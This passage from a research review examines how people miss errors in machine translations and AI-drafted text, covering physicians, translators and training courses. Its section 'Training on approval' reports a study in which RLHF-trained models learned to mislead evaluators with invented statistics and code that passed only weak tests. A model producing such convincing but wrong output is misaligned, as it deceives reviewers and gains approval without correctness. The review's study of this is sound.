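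Some of the results support this reading. Visitors with less Spanish rated the translations lower overall and were less confident in their choices, whereas trusting the machine too much should have made them more confident. The misleading errors didn't change their confidence, but this doesn't favour either explanation, because confidence would stay the same whether they believed every translation or couldn't judge any of them.

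The picture task is a poor test of over-trust, however, because it gave visitors no way to decline. A visitor who knew no Spanish and strongly doubted the English would still do best to follow it, since it was the only information they had. Their choices would look the same whether or not they trusted the machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let people ask a Spanish speaker, perhaps with a small penalty for asking. People who had only lacked a way to check would often ask, unlike people who trusted the machine too much. The Israeli police could have asked an Arabic speaker and didn't, which looks more like over-trust.

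In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review. Before receiving any help, the participants sent 51% of the faulty translations for review and judged the other 49% safe to share.

Participants also sent 27% of the good translations for review, so they could only slightly distinguish good translations from bad ones. They had a reason to avoid unnecessary reviews, because they earned a bonus if more than 70% of their decisions were correct. The results suggest that many people doubt a translation they can't read, but often doubt the wrong sentences.

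The museum visitors' own accounts add little. They chose one of three descriptions of their approach: no particular strategy, comparing the Spanish with the English, or using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who saw misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the texts. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that people try harder to compare after losing points because of an error, but don't succeed if they don't know the language. But a visitor could have ticked "comparison" after looking for a few familiar words, and people may describe their approach differently once they know they chose wrongly.

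The setting also limits the conclusions. Participants lost nothing by choosing the wrong picture, and four messages are too few to show how trust develops over time. Xiao and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a study at a language museum may read more carefully than most users. The game can show which errors people notice when they are looking for them, but not how they would act on a doctor's instructions.

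### Quality labels and back-translation for doctors

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two aids for judging translations with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each physician read 28 English sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They did this first without help, then again with one of the aids.

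Thirty physicians saw a quality label. A quality-estimation program scored each translation, and the researchers converted the score into one of three labels: the meaning is consistent with the source, the translation retains most of the meaning, or it preserves only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, made by putting the Chinese back through Google Translate into English.

Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They rated nine as posing a moderate to life-threatening risk. The quality labels were a poor guide to these nine. Two were labeled as consistent with the source, five as retaining most of the meaning, and only two received the lowest label.

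The labels nevertheless improved the physicians' decisions overall. The researchers used a score that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100, but hardly changed with back-translation (from 7.9 to 8.6). The advantage came from the adequate translations, which the physicians with labels judged better. Those with back-translations did better on the inadequate ones, and the paper gives these examples:

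| English sentence (shortened) | Risk from the translation | Withheld it, with back-translation | Withheld it, with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
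| Fainting due to a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive after taking norco | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

A back-translation can expose an error because it restates the machine's output in a language the sender can read. If the nurse had the English leaflet translated back into French, she would probably see *Le traitement doit être arrêté avant l'opération* ("The treatment must be stopped before the operation") and notice at once that it reverses her instruction. The label "retains most of the meaning" would be true in a sense, since only the negation is missing, but she could not learn from it that the omission could harm someone.

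Back-translation is an unreliable check, however, because the second pass through the machine can add errors of its own. One sentence in the study began "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness", and came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness". Chinese verbs don't mark tense as English ones do, so the present tense could easily have arisen on the way back. A physician can't tell from the English which pass changed the tense, and may reject a sound translation. That would help explain why back-translation did not improve decisions overall.

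The second pass can also hide an error. A machine that wrongly translates *éventuellement* as "eventually" might translate "eventually" back as *éventuellement*, and the sender would see the original word and feel reassured. Something like this may have happened with the sentence about ibuprofen, where back-translation helped very little. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people wrote to a hotel in a language they didn't know. Back-translation made them more confident in their messages without improving the translations.

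Physicians who saw the quality labels reported more confidence in them (2.6 out of 5) than the other group reported in Google's translations (1.6), although more of the harmful errors got through with the labels. The experiment had no group that judged the sentences twice without help, so practice could explain some of the improvement with labels. It also used a much higher share of dangerous sentences than real discharge instructions contain. Nine of its 28 translations carried a risk of significant harm, compared with 8% of Google's Chinese translations in an earlier study. In ordinary use, more of the translations would be sound, so needless rejections would matter more.

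### Four aids for deciding whether to share

Ki and colleagues compared back-translation with three other aids. Their 72 participants judged 20 Spanish translations of public information about COVID-19, first unaided and then with one of the aids, so about 18 people used each. Ten translations were safe to share, though five of these had minor flaws such as a misspelling. The other ten needed review. Most of their errors were serious: six changed the meaning, two left something out and one added something. The researchers took all of these serious errors from a collection of human translations with planted errors.

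The aids worked as follows:

- Highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish, using xCOMET, the program from the experiments with translators.
- An explanation from a language model described the translation's quality in one or two sentences.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish in English.
- A question table listed questions about the English original, such as "Who declared it a pandemic?", with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation. Answers that differed appeared in another colour.

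The last two columns below are calculated from the changes of mind that Ki and colleagues report.

| Aid | Correct on good translations | Correct on faulty translations | Faulty translations first passed, then caught | Good translations first passed, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% | | |
| Highlights | 75% | 55% | 31% | 15% |
| Explanation | 71% | 68% | 53% | 24% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% | 42% | 8% |
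| Question table | 85% | 69% | 47% | 12% |

Highlights helped professional translators find planted errors but made no significant difference for these participants. The highlighted words were in a language the participants couldn't read, and one participant complained that the highlights were useless without the words' meaning.

With the explanations, people caught the largest share of the errors they had first missed, but they also rejected almost a quarter of the good translations they had first accepted. Some of the gain on faulty translations may therefore have come from people growing more suspicious of every translation. With the question table, they caught nearly as many errors and made half as many needless rejections. The table shows readers which facts to compare, and a reversed instruction that they might overlook in a whole sentence would be hard to miss as "yes" beside "no".

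Back-translation helped more here than it did with the physicians, improving decisions on good translations as well as faulty ones. This may be partly because the errors were planted. The researchers had altered Spanish written by people, so the machine that translated it back was not reversing its own mistakes. Ki and colleagues don't report results for each type of error, so we can't tell from their experiment whether any of the aids exposed omissions better than changes of meaning.

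Even with the question table, participants passed 31% of the faulty translations. A readable comparison helps only if the person makes it carefully and understands both texts. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers an English text beside an output described as its translation into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared two versions of each output, an easy-to-read paraphrase by a language model and a revision of that paraphrase that restored lost content. These participants rated the overall quality "compared to the original source text" on a scale from 1 to 7.

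With simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, although the paraphrase had again lost much more of the original. People may not have noticed the loss because the source was hard to follow, or they may have noticed it and valued the easier English. A single rating can't distinguish these explanations. Mao and colleagues also used only two texts of each kind and collected the ratings of the two versions in separate periods, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result.

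None of these aids was tested on people in the patient's position. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit such readers and that the explanations would have to be in the readers' own language. The question table would also have to be rebuilt, using questions drawn from a machine's version of the source. Highlights might be more useful to a patient than they were to the senders, because the marked words would be in a language the patient can read. A patient who saw "must be stopped" marked as doubtful could at least call the hospital before stopping the treatment.

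## Reviewing text written by language models

A doctor who checks a drafted reply to a patient has no source text to compare it with, as a translator would. To check a sentence such as "Your last blood test was normal", the doctor has to open the patient's record and judge whether the result counts as normal for this patient. Someone who reviews a summary is closer to a post-editor, because there is an original, though it may be far longer than the summary. Someone who reviews an answer to an open question may have to find the evidence first.

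*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently. If that applies to prose, we would expect reviewers of language-model text to miss at least as many errors of meaning as translators do. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, and there is less of it than there is on translation.

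### Doctors and drafted replies

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

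Some physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits. If these are the lowest and highest figures for the four drafts, between seven and nine physicians sent each draft unedited. Since an average of about 13 missed each error, roughly five physicians per draft changed something but left the error in. This looks like the pattern from translation, but neither summary describes what those physicians changed, so we don't know whether they were correcting the style.

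Professional translators without highlights corrected a little over 60% of comparable planted errors, excluding wrong acronyms, which they almost always missed. The physicians corrected about a third. The errors were different, and a translator has the source on the same screen, so the gap doesn't show that physicians read less carefully. It's also unclear how many of the physicians' misses came from inattention. Nobody seems to have pointed out the errors afterwards and asked the physicians to fix them, and no group wrote replies without a draft. Some physicians might have left out the same warning when writing on their own.

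Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These ratings are a poor check on quality, because a physician who missed an error has no reason to rate the draft lower for it.

Doctors can also ignore a draft, and usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live trials, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors warn that editing a draft may take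 longer than writing a reply from scratch.

Doctors' low use of the drafts limits how many faulty ones reach patients, but it is weak evidence of how well doctors check the drafts they keep. They may be discarding the drafts that contain errors, or they may be discarding those that sound wrong and keeping those that read well. In the second case, the remaining errors would be the hardest to see.

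### Clinical notes and reports

Reviewers did better in some studies of clinical documents. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 notes that a language model had drafted for patients leaving an emergency department. The audit found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each completed a note from the draft with the invented procedures. Five removed the invention, and the least experienced physician left it in.

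A single error can't establish a detection rate, but the study includes a comparison that the experiment with patient messages seems to lack. The same six physicians had also written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions. In 21 of these 36 notes (58%), the physician left out the same item as the model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the missing details were minor, but it may also be that physicians and the model tend to overlook the same things. Either way, a reviewer who would not have included a detail is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

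*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in medical notes, also singles out omissions as hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It also reports the most encouraging result in this area, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition software typically errs by mishearing words, which often turns a sentence into nonsense. Those notes are more like the output of statistical machine translation than a language model's prose, so the drop may be due more to how obvious the errors were than to the reviewers' skill.

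Doctors also do well when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. Some of these were surface errors, so the rates are higher than they would be for errors of meaning alone. The instructions probably mattered too, as they did in the Moses experiments, and a physician replying to a patient has to do more than look for errors.

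None of these studies isolates the effect of fluent wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but adds that the studies it identified did not test this directly. The experiment it describes in most detail, by Dratsch and colleagues, involved no prose. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each one that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

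| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A category alone, with no accompanying prose, misled most of the radiologists most of the time, and it misled the most experienced over half the time. So when a physician approves a well-written draft that contains a mistake, the good writing may not be the reason. The physician might have accepted the same mistake in a badly written draft or in a category alone.

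### Training on approval

The way developers train language models is a further reason to expect errors that reviewers miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that the second program rates its answers more highly. The raters have the same weaknesses as other reviewers, and if they overlook a type of error, the training doesn't discourage it.

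Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. Raters approve every correct answer, and they approve 30% of the wrong ones when these are clumsy but 60% when they are convincing. The figures are invented, but they show how the incentive works:

- At the start, with clumsy wrong answers, the approval rate is 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 65%.
- If the model learns only to make its wrong answers convincing, approval rises to 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80%.
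- If the wrong answers stay clumsy, the model has to get about 71% of the questions right to reach the same 80%.

Training pushes towards whichever change is easier to make. Learning to write a convincing argument is often easier than learning to answer a hard question, so form can improve faster than correctness. The developers see approval rise from 65% to 80% whether the answers have become more correct or only more convincing.

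*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training, in which nobody sets out to make the model misleading. In the first of two tasks, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Evaluators judged each model's output from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it. For the passages, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

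The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either earlier evaluators' judgements of similar arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They had too few human ratings to train the programming model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

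| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. The last column is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

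If we assume that accuracy did not change at all, we can combine the first two columns to check whether evaluators simply approved more outputs, right and wrong alike. For every 100 programs they judged, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong ones and rejected about as many correct ones as before. With general preferences, they approved about eight more wrong answers per 100. When judging similar arguments, they became worse at recognising both right and wrong answers, approving about 11 more wrong ones per 100 and rejecting about five more correct ones. Their error rate on that task was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

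Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also earned twice as much for a correct judgement on a question as for a wrong one. A few gullible people didn't cause the increase in errors, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors with the trained model. The researchers also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore comes from what the training rewards rather than from training itself.

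Errors became harder to catch for different reasons in the two tasks. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable. The trained model once supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statement and statistics indicated the answer was correct. It also seldom contradicted itself, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily.

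The trained programming model, by contrast, wrote code that was harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Evaluators struggled to follow it and had to rely on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test. The experiment's finding is that training on a weak check produces errors that the check misses, whether the check is a reader's sense of a good argument or a couple of easy tests. Because the code was hard to read, the experiment isn't really evidence that fluency hides errors.

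The three-minute time limit also matters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators could look for a few key sentences but otherwise had to rely on the argument. Even before the training, their error rates were just over 40%, close to guessing. A reviewer with an hour and the whole passage would probably do better, but many people who check summaries at work have closer to three minutes.

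The experiment used small models with about 7 billion parameters, based on systems from 2023. Current models are far more capable, and we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect is in them. Its size would depend partly on how much of their training rewards approval and how much rewards answers that a program can verify.

### Length and references as signs of quality

In 2021, before language models came into wide use, Clark and colleagues reported in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* that evaluators of machine-generated text often based their judgements on its form. But the evaluators' task was to tell whether a person or a machine had written a text. Spelling and style are reasonable clues for that purpose, so the study doesn't show that the same people would have used them to decide whether a text was true.

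In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three evaluators to judge the quality of answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators didn't know which chatbot had produced which answer. The first two rounds asked about real events and everyday problems, and the evaluators scored the answers on scales for qualities such as correctness and relevance. In the third round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that didn't exist, such as an invented UNESCO charter and Brussels summit, and the evaluators reported any errors they saw.

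The evaluators tended to treat long, formally structured answers with many references as good ones. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". They often gave high scores to answers whose references were out of date, irrelevant or impossible to open. When a user said that a trip to Japan could take place only in mid-May, one chatbot suggested three cherry-blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. Evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced information. In the third round, one chatbot correctly stated that the UNESCO charter didn't exist but then listed the changes UNESCO had supposedly made, and no evaluator reported it.

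The evidence is weak, however. All three evaluators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study, and the researchers give no rates of missed errors. They also never showed the same answer with and without its references, so they can't separate the effect of references from that of everything else in a long answer. Oliveira and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they were less accurate.

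Experts who rate a text's form and content separately seem able to distinguish the two. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies to patients by doctors and ten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They rated GPT-3.5's replies significantly higher for readability and empathy, but not for accuracy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews a study in which peer reviewers often found papers written with AI help more polished but less substantive. These judgments don't show that experts notice particular wrong sentences, since a reader can be right that a text is thin or sound overall while missing every individual error in it.

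### Grammar corrections that change the meaning

People also use language models to correct their own writing. They can check the corrected text against their draft, and they usually know what the draft was supposed to mean. But a writer who has asked only for grammar corrections has little reason to look for changes of meaning.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The students wrote the essays, about self-driving cars, in 2021, and each revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the experts' comments to three recent models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

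One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to edit the grammar, a model changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence is grammatical and contains the same ideas, but its reason now contradicts its conclusion. As with "must be stopped" in the hospital leaflet, a reader who notices only the topic will see nothing wrong.

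Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes across all the essays by converting each version into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. Students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when a model had to complete or expand an essay, but they were still considerable when it was asked to correct grammar or make minimal edits.

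An embedding reflects wording and style as well as meaning, so these distances don't measure how many sentences changed in meaning. The models certainly changed the style, using 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns even when told to make minimal edits. The experts' comments also complicate the result, because some concerned claims and evidence. A model that received those comments with a request to correct grammar had conflicting instructions, and could have changed an argument because the expert had criticised it. The shifts were larger when the researchers repeated the analysis without the comments, so the comments probably don't explain the overall result, though they could explain individual examples.

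Nobody asked the students to check the models' revisions, so the study can't show how many of the changes they would have caught. The many stylistic changes would make checking harder. A program that compares two versions would mark the reversed argument the same way as dozens of swapped adjectives, and a writer who has approved twenty harmless changes might well approve a harmful one next.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on approval could be partly responsible. A model trained to please most people, with no way of learning what a particular writer means, may drift towards whatever most people find convincing. This is a conjecture, as they didn't compare models with and without such training.

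### Cases from use

Faulty machine text has also passed professional review outside experiments. Oliveira and colleagues mention the controversy over a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that contained content invented by a language model, which they take as an example of people using such content without rigorous checking. The case shows that invented material can get past a large firm whose clients pay for its expertise, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

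To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many reports the firm had drafted with a language model, how many of those drafts contained errors, and how often someone corrected the errors before publication. When someone did, the press had nothing to report. The known cases are also the ones in which an outsider looked closely enough to find the problem, and it is easier to prove that a reference is invented than that a summary is subtly wrong. A collection of such cases would therefore probably contain too many fabricated sources and too few reversed or missing statements.

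Errors also survive review in work that isn't known to involve a language model. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to look for mistakes in published AI research papers. In a random sample of 60 papers, people checked the 316 possible mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, more than four per paper. They judged 86 of these to be substantive. The papers probably contained more, because the system found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted in a separate test. Unlike the Deloitte case, this study gives a rate of mistakes per published paper. We still can't calculate a correction rate from it, because nobody knows how many mistakes the authors and reviewers removed before publication.

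A published error, like the students' finished translations, doesn't show how the review failed. Someone may have read the Deloitte report carelessly, or approved it without reading it. An employer could at least distinguish these two cases by checking who opened the document and for how long.

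## Training courses and what they changed

Students get better at post-editing during a translation degree even if nobody teaches it, so a special course has to improve their work more than the degree alone does. In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, Lesznyák (2026) measured this progress between the first and second year of a general translator training programme, using the average number of errors in the finished work. Thirteen students post-edited a machine translation in both years, and ten others translated from scratch.

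| Errors | Post-editing, year 1 | Post-editing, year 2 | From scratch, year 1 | From scratch, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.2 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluency | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Style | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Terminology | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The post-editors left 38% fewer fluency errors in the second year, a statistically significant change, but only 10% fewer accuracy errors, which could easily be chance. The students who translated from scratch improved most in accuracy, by 22%, although this fell just short of significance. Ordinary training seems to have made the post-editors better at repairing form but hardly better at repairing meaning. They also had less room to improve in accuracy, since their first-year work already contained fewer accuracy errors than the other group's second-year work. With such small groups, the difference in progress between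 them was not significant either.

Terminology errors rose significantly among the post-editors. Lesznyák suspects that students relied on poor online sources, and adds that probably nobody had warned them that machine translation is weak on terminology. Most post-editing courses start with such a warning.

### Teaching the machine's typical errors

The simplest method is to show students the mistakes that machines often make and let them practise on examples. Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022), in *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students*, built a ten-hour course of this kind for Chinese students taking a master's in translation in Spain. It covered six types of error in Google's translations from Chinese into Spanish: accuracy, omission, official names, prepositions, word order and formal style.

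In the first two-hour session, the teacher explained each type of error with an example, and the students worked in pairs to find and correct more. The exercises had three levels. Students first had to notice that something was wrong, then name the type of error, and finally correct it. The second session covered how machine translation works and what a post-editor is expected to do. Students then did another six hours of exercises at home, with solutions.

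Eight students volunteered for the course, and eight classmates who did not take it were the comparison group. Both groups edited the same ten sentences before the course and again a month later, a few days after it ended. Nine of the sentences contained one error each. For each error, a student scored 0 for missing it, 1 for highlighting it without editing it, 2 for a wrong correction and 3 for a right one.

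| Error in the sentence | Untrained, before → after | Trained, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (average of 2 sentences) | 2.2 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 3.0 |
| Official name (average of 2 sentences) | 1.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 3.0 |
| Preposition | 0.4 → 1.4 | 0.3 → 2.8 |
| Word order | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 2.3 |
| Formal style | 1.0 → 1.1 | 1.0 → 2.3 |
| Accuracy, first sentence | 1.1 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 2.4 |
| Accuracy, second sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.5 |

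After the course, all eight trained students corrected both omissions and both official names. Omissions are errors of meaning, so the course improved more than grammar. The accuracy errors were harder to correct. Zhang and Torres-Hostench later decided that the second accuracy sentence was a bad example and have replaced it, so only one sentence provides evidence on mistranslation. The trained students improved on that sentence about as much as they did on formal style.

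The course gave more useful advice on some errors than on others. It taught students to check every official name and not to trust the machine's version, which told them where to look and what to do. For accuracy, it taught them to spot differences in meaning between the two texts, which describes the whole job but doesn't tell them which words to compare. The eye-movement experiments with proofreaders suggest that people change how they read to suit the particular errors they expect, so vague advice would probably achieve less.

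The study is also the best evidence on whether training improves detection or just produces more edits. The trained students made about as many edits after the course as before (14.1 on average, compared with 13.5), but the number of successful ones rose from 3.0 to 7.0, out of nine that the sentences needed. When the untrained students saw the sentences again, they made many more edits (16.0, up from 11.5), but hardly any more successful ones (4.9, up from 4.4).

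Some of the gain may have come from greater confidence. In the screen recordings of the first test, most students looked up prepositions and grammar online, then left the sentence unchanged because they were unsure of their Spanish. These students had noticed a possible problem, and a course can help by telling them that machines do get such things wrong.

There are several reasons for caution about these results. Zhang and Torres-Hostench point out that the volunteers were probably keener than their classmates. The course also closely matched the test. It taught the same six types of error, its example sentences came from the same textbook, and the teachers added an hour on prepositions because students had done badly on them the first time. Only one test sentence was free of errors, too few to measure false alarms, although the trained students added no mistake to it. A sentence with a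 single error is also much easier to search than a page.

In *Does a Formal Post-Editing Training Affect the Performance of Novice Post-Editors?*, Dede and Antonova-Ünlü (2022) randomly assigned half of 20 Turkish translation students to a brief course on machine translation systems, their typical errors, and how to post-edit step by step. Both groups then post-edited Google's Turkish translation of a continuous text, a 239-word English air-conditioner manual. The translation contained 21 errors, ten of them in accuracy.

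Trained students left 8.3 errors on average and untrained ones 14.8, a significant difference. The trained students did not take significantly longer or change significantly more of the text, which again suggests that they made better edits, not just more. But Dede and Antonova-Ünlü counted the remaining errors only as a total. A student with eight errors left might have corrected some of every type, or might have fixed all the style, spelling and terminology errors and left eight of the ten accuracy errors. Most students left the word *çatışma* for a "conflict" between neighbours, which suggests something far more violent than the English, but they did correct a word that the machine had turned into a swear word.

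Random assignment also did less than it should have to make the groups comparable, because only 11 of the 20 students finished, six trained and five untrained. Three of the five untrained students had grade averages below 3.00, compared with one of the six trained students. The paper's conclusion implies that only the trained group was told to aim for the quality of a human translation. If so, the untrained students may have left errors because they thought a rougher text would do.

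### Labelling errors before correcting them

In another kind of course, students label every error in the machine's text, using a fixed list of error types, before they correct anything. Having to name each error is meant to make students decide what is wrong with the sentence instead of just smoothing the wording. A list with headings for omissions, additions and mistranslations should also remind students to look for them. In the hospital leaflet, a student would mark "must be stopped" as a mistranslation under "accuracy" and would then know to correct it from the French.

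The weakness of the idea is that students can't label an error they haven't noticed. Labelling an error may improve the correction, but the exercise improves detection only if the headings change how students read.

*Post-Editing Oriented Human Quality Evaluation of Neural Machine Translation in Translator Training* (Öner and Öner Bulut, 2021) describes a master's course in Istanbul whose teachers and students adapted the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme. Their version had five main headings: accuracy, fluency, style, terminology and verity, which covers content that doesn't suit the readers or their culture. Accuracy alone had more than a dozen subheadings, such as false friends, wrong numbers and overly literal translations. Each student received an environmental blog post or a film or television review, with Google's translation. They labelled the errors, then used the labels to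 produce their own translation, a full post-edit and a light post-edit. The class discussed difficult cases in weekly workshops.

The only measure was an anonymous questionnaire, which 11 of the 15 students completed. Ten of the 11 said labelling helped them considerably with post-editing, and nine felt more able to judge translations. Eight found labelling difficult. One wrote that with neural output "you just don't know if it's an error or not", whereas the older systems' mistakes had been easy to see.

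These answers show that students liked the method and found it demanding, but not that they missed fewer errors. Four students agreed that they had missed errors while labelling and had to correct them later, and students couldn't report errors they had missed both times. Their confidence is a poor substitute for a test, since Zhang and Qian's students felt surer of the less accurate texts.

A Hungarian study by Kóbor and Szlávik (2024), *Hibaazonosítás és -tudatosítás az utószerkesztési kompetencia fejlesztésében*, did measure detection. It involved 15 final-semester students at two universities and used the categories with which the European Commission's translation service grades freelance work. The idea came from the teachers' earlier translation courses, in which students went on "error hunts" through human translations and discussed the causes of what they found. In this study, the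 students did many joint class exercises on identifying errors. At the start and end of the semester, each student received a news article of about 200 words with Google's Hungarian translation and marked whatever seemed problematic. The two articles came from the same magazine, and the teachers had agreed beforehand on about 35 errors in each.

| Type of error | Found at the start | Found at the end |
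|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% | 47% |
| Language (grammar, spelling) | 17% | 46% |
| Terminology | 43% | 72% |
| Style | 42% | 48% |
| All errors | 34.7% | 50.3% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one place the starting rate for terminology is 56%, which would cut the improvement from 29 points to 16. The accuracy figures hardly vary and suggest a real improvement in finding errors of meaning, though a smaller one than in grammar. At the start, the students found a smaller share of the grammar errors than of the accuracy errors, the opposite of what one would expect if they attended to form and neglected meaning.

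Kóbor and Szlávik also looked at the errors that none of the 15 students had found. Nearly all were serious mistranslations in well-formed Hungarian. The second article, for instance, was about the EU letting in Ukrainian grain without tariffs, which the English called "tariff-free imports for Kyiv". The machine translated this as tariff-free imports to Kyiv, which reversed the direction of trade. The students missed the error even though they had the English in front of them and had spent a semester identifying errors in class. Their average for accuracy had gone up, but they still missed the errors most like "must be stopped".

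Part of the overall increase may not reflect better detection. The study had no comparison group, and one article could have been easier than the other. The paper also does not report how many sound passages students marked as wrong. A student who learned only to be more suspicious, and marked at random a quarter of the passages they would earlier have left alone, would have gone from finding 35% of the errors to 51%. It is unlikely that all the students did this, and the uneven gains across the categories make it less likely. But with an error about every six words, marking more passages would catch many errors by chance, and it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from this without a false-alarm rate. Kóbor and Szlávik call the study a pilot and planned to continue it with correction tasks.

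### Telling necessary edits from unnecessary ones

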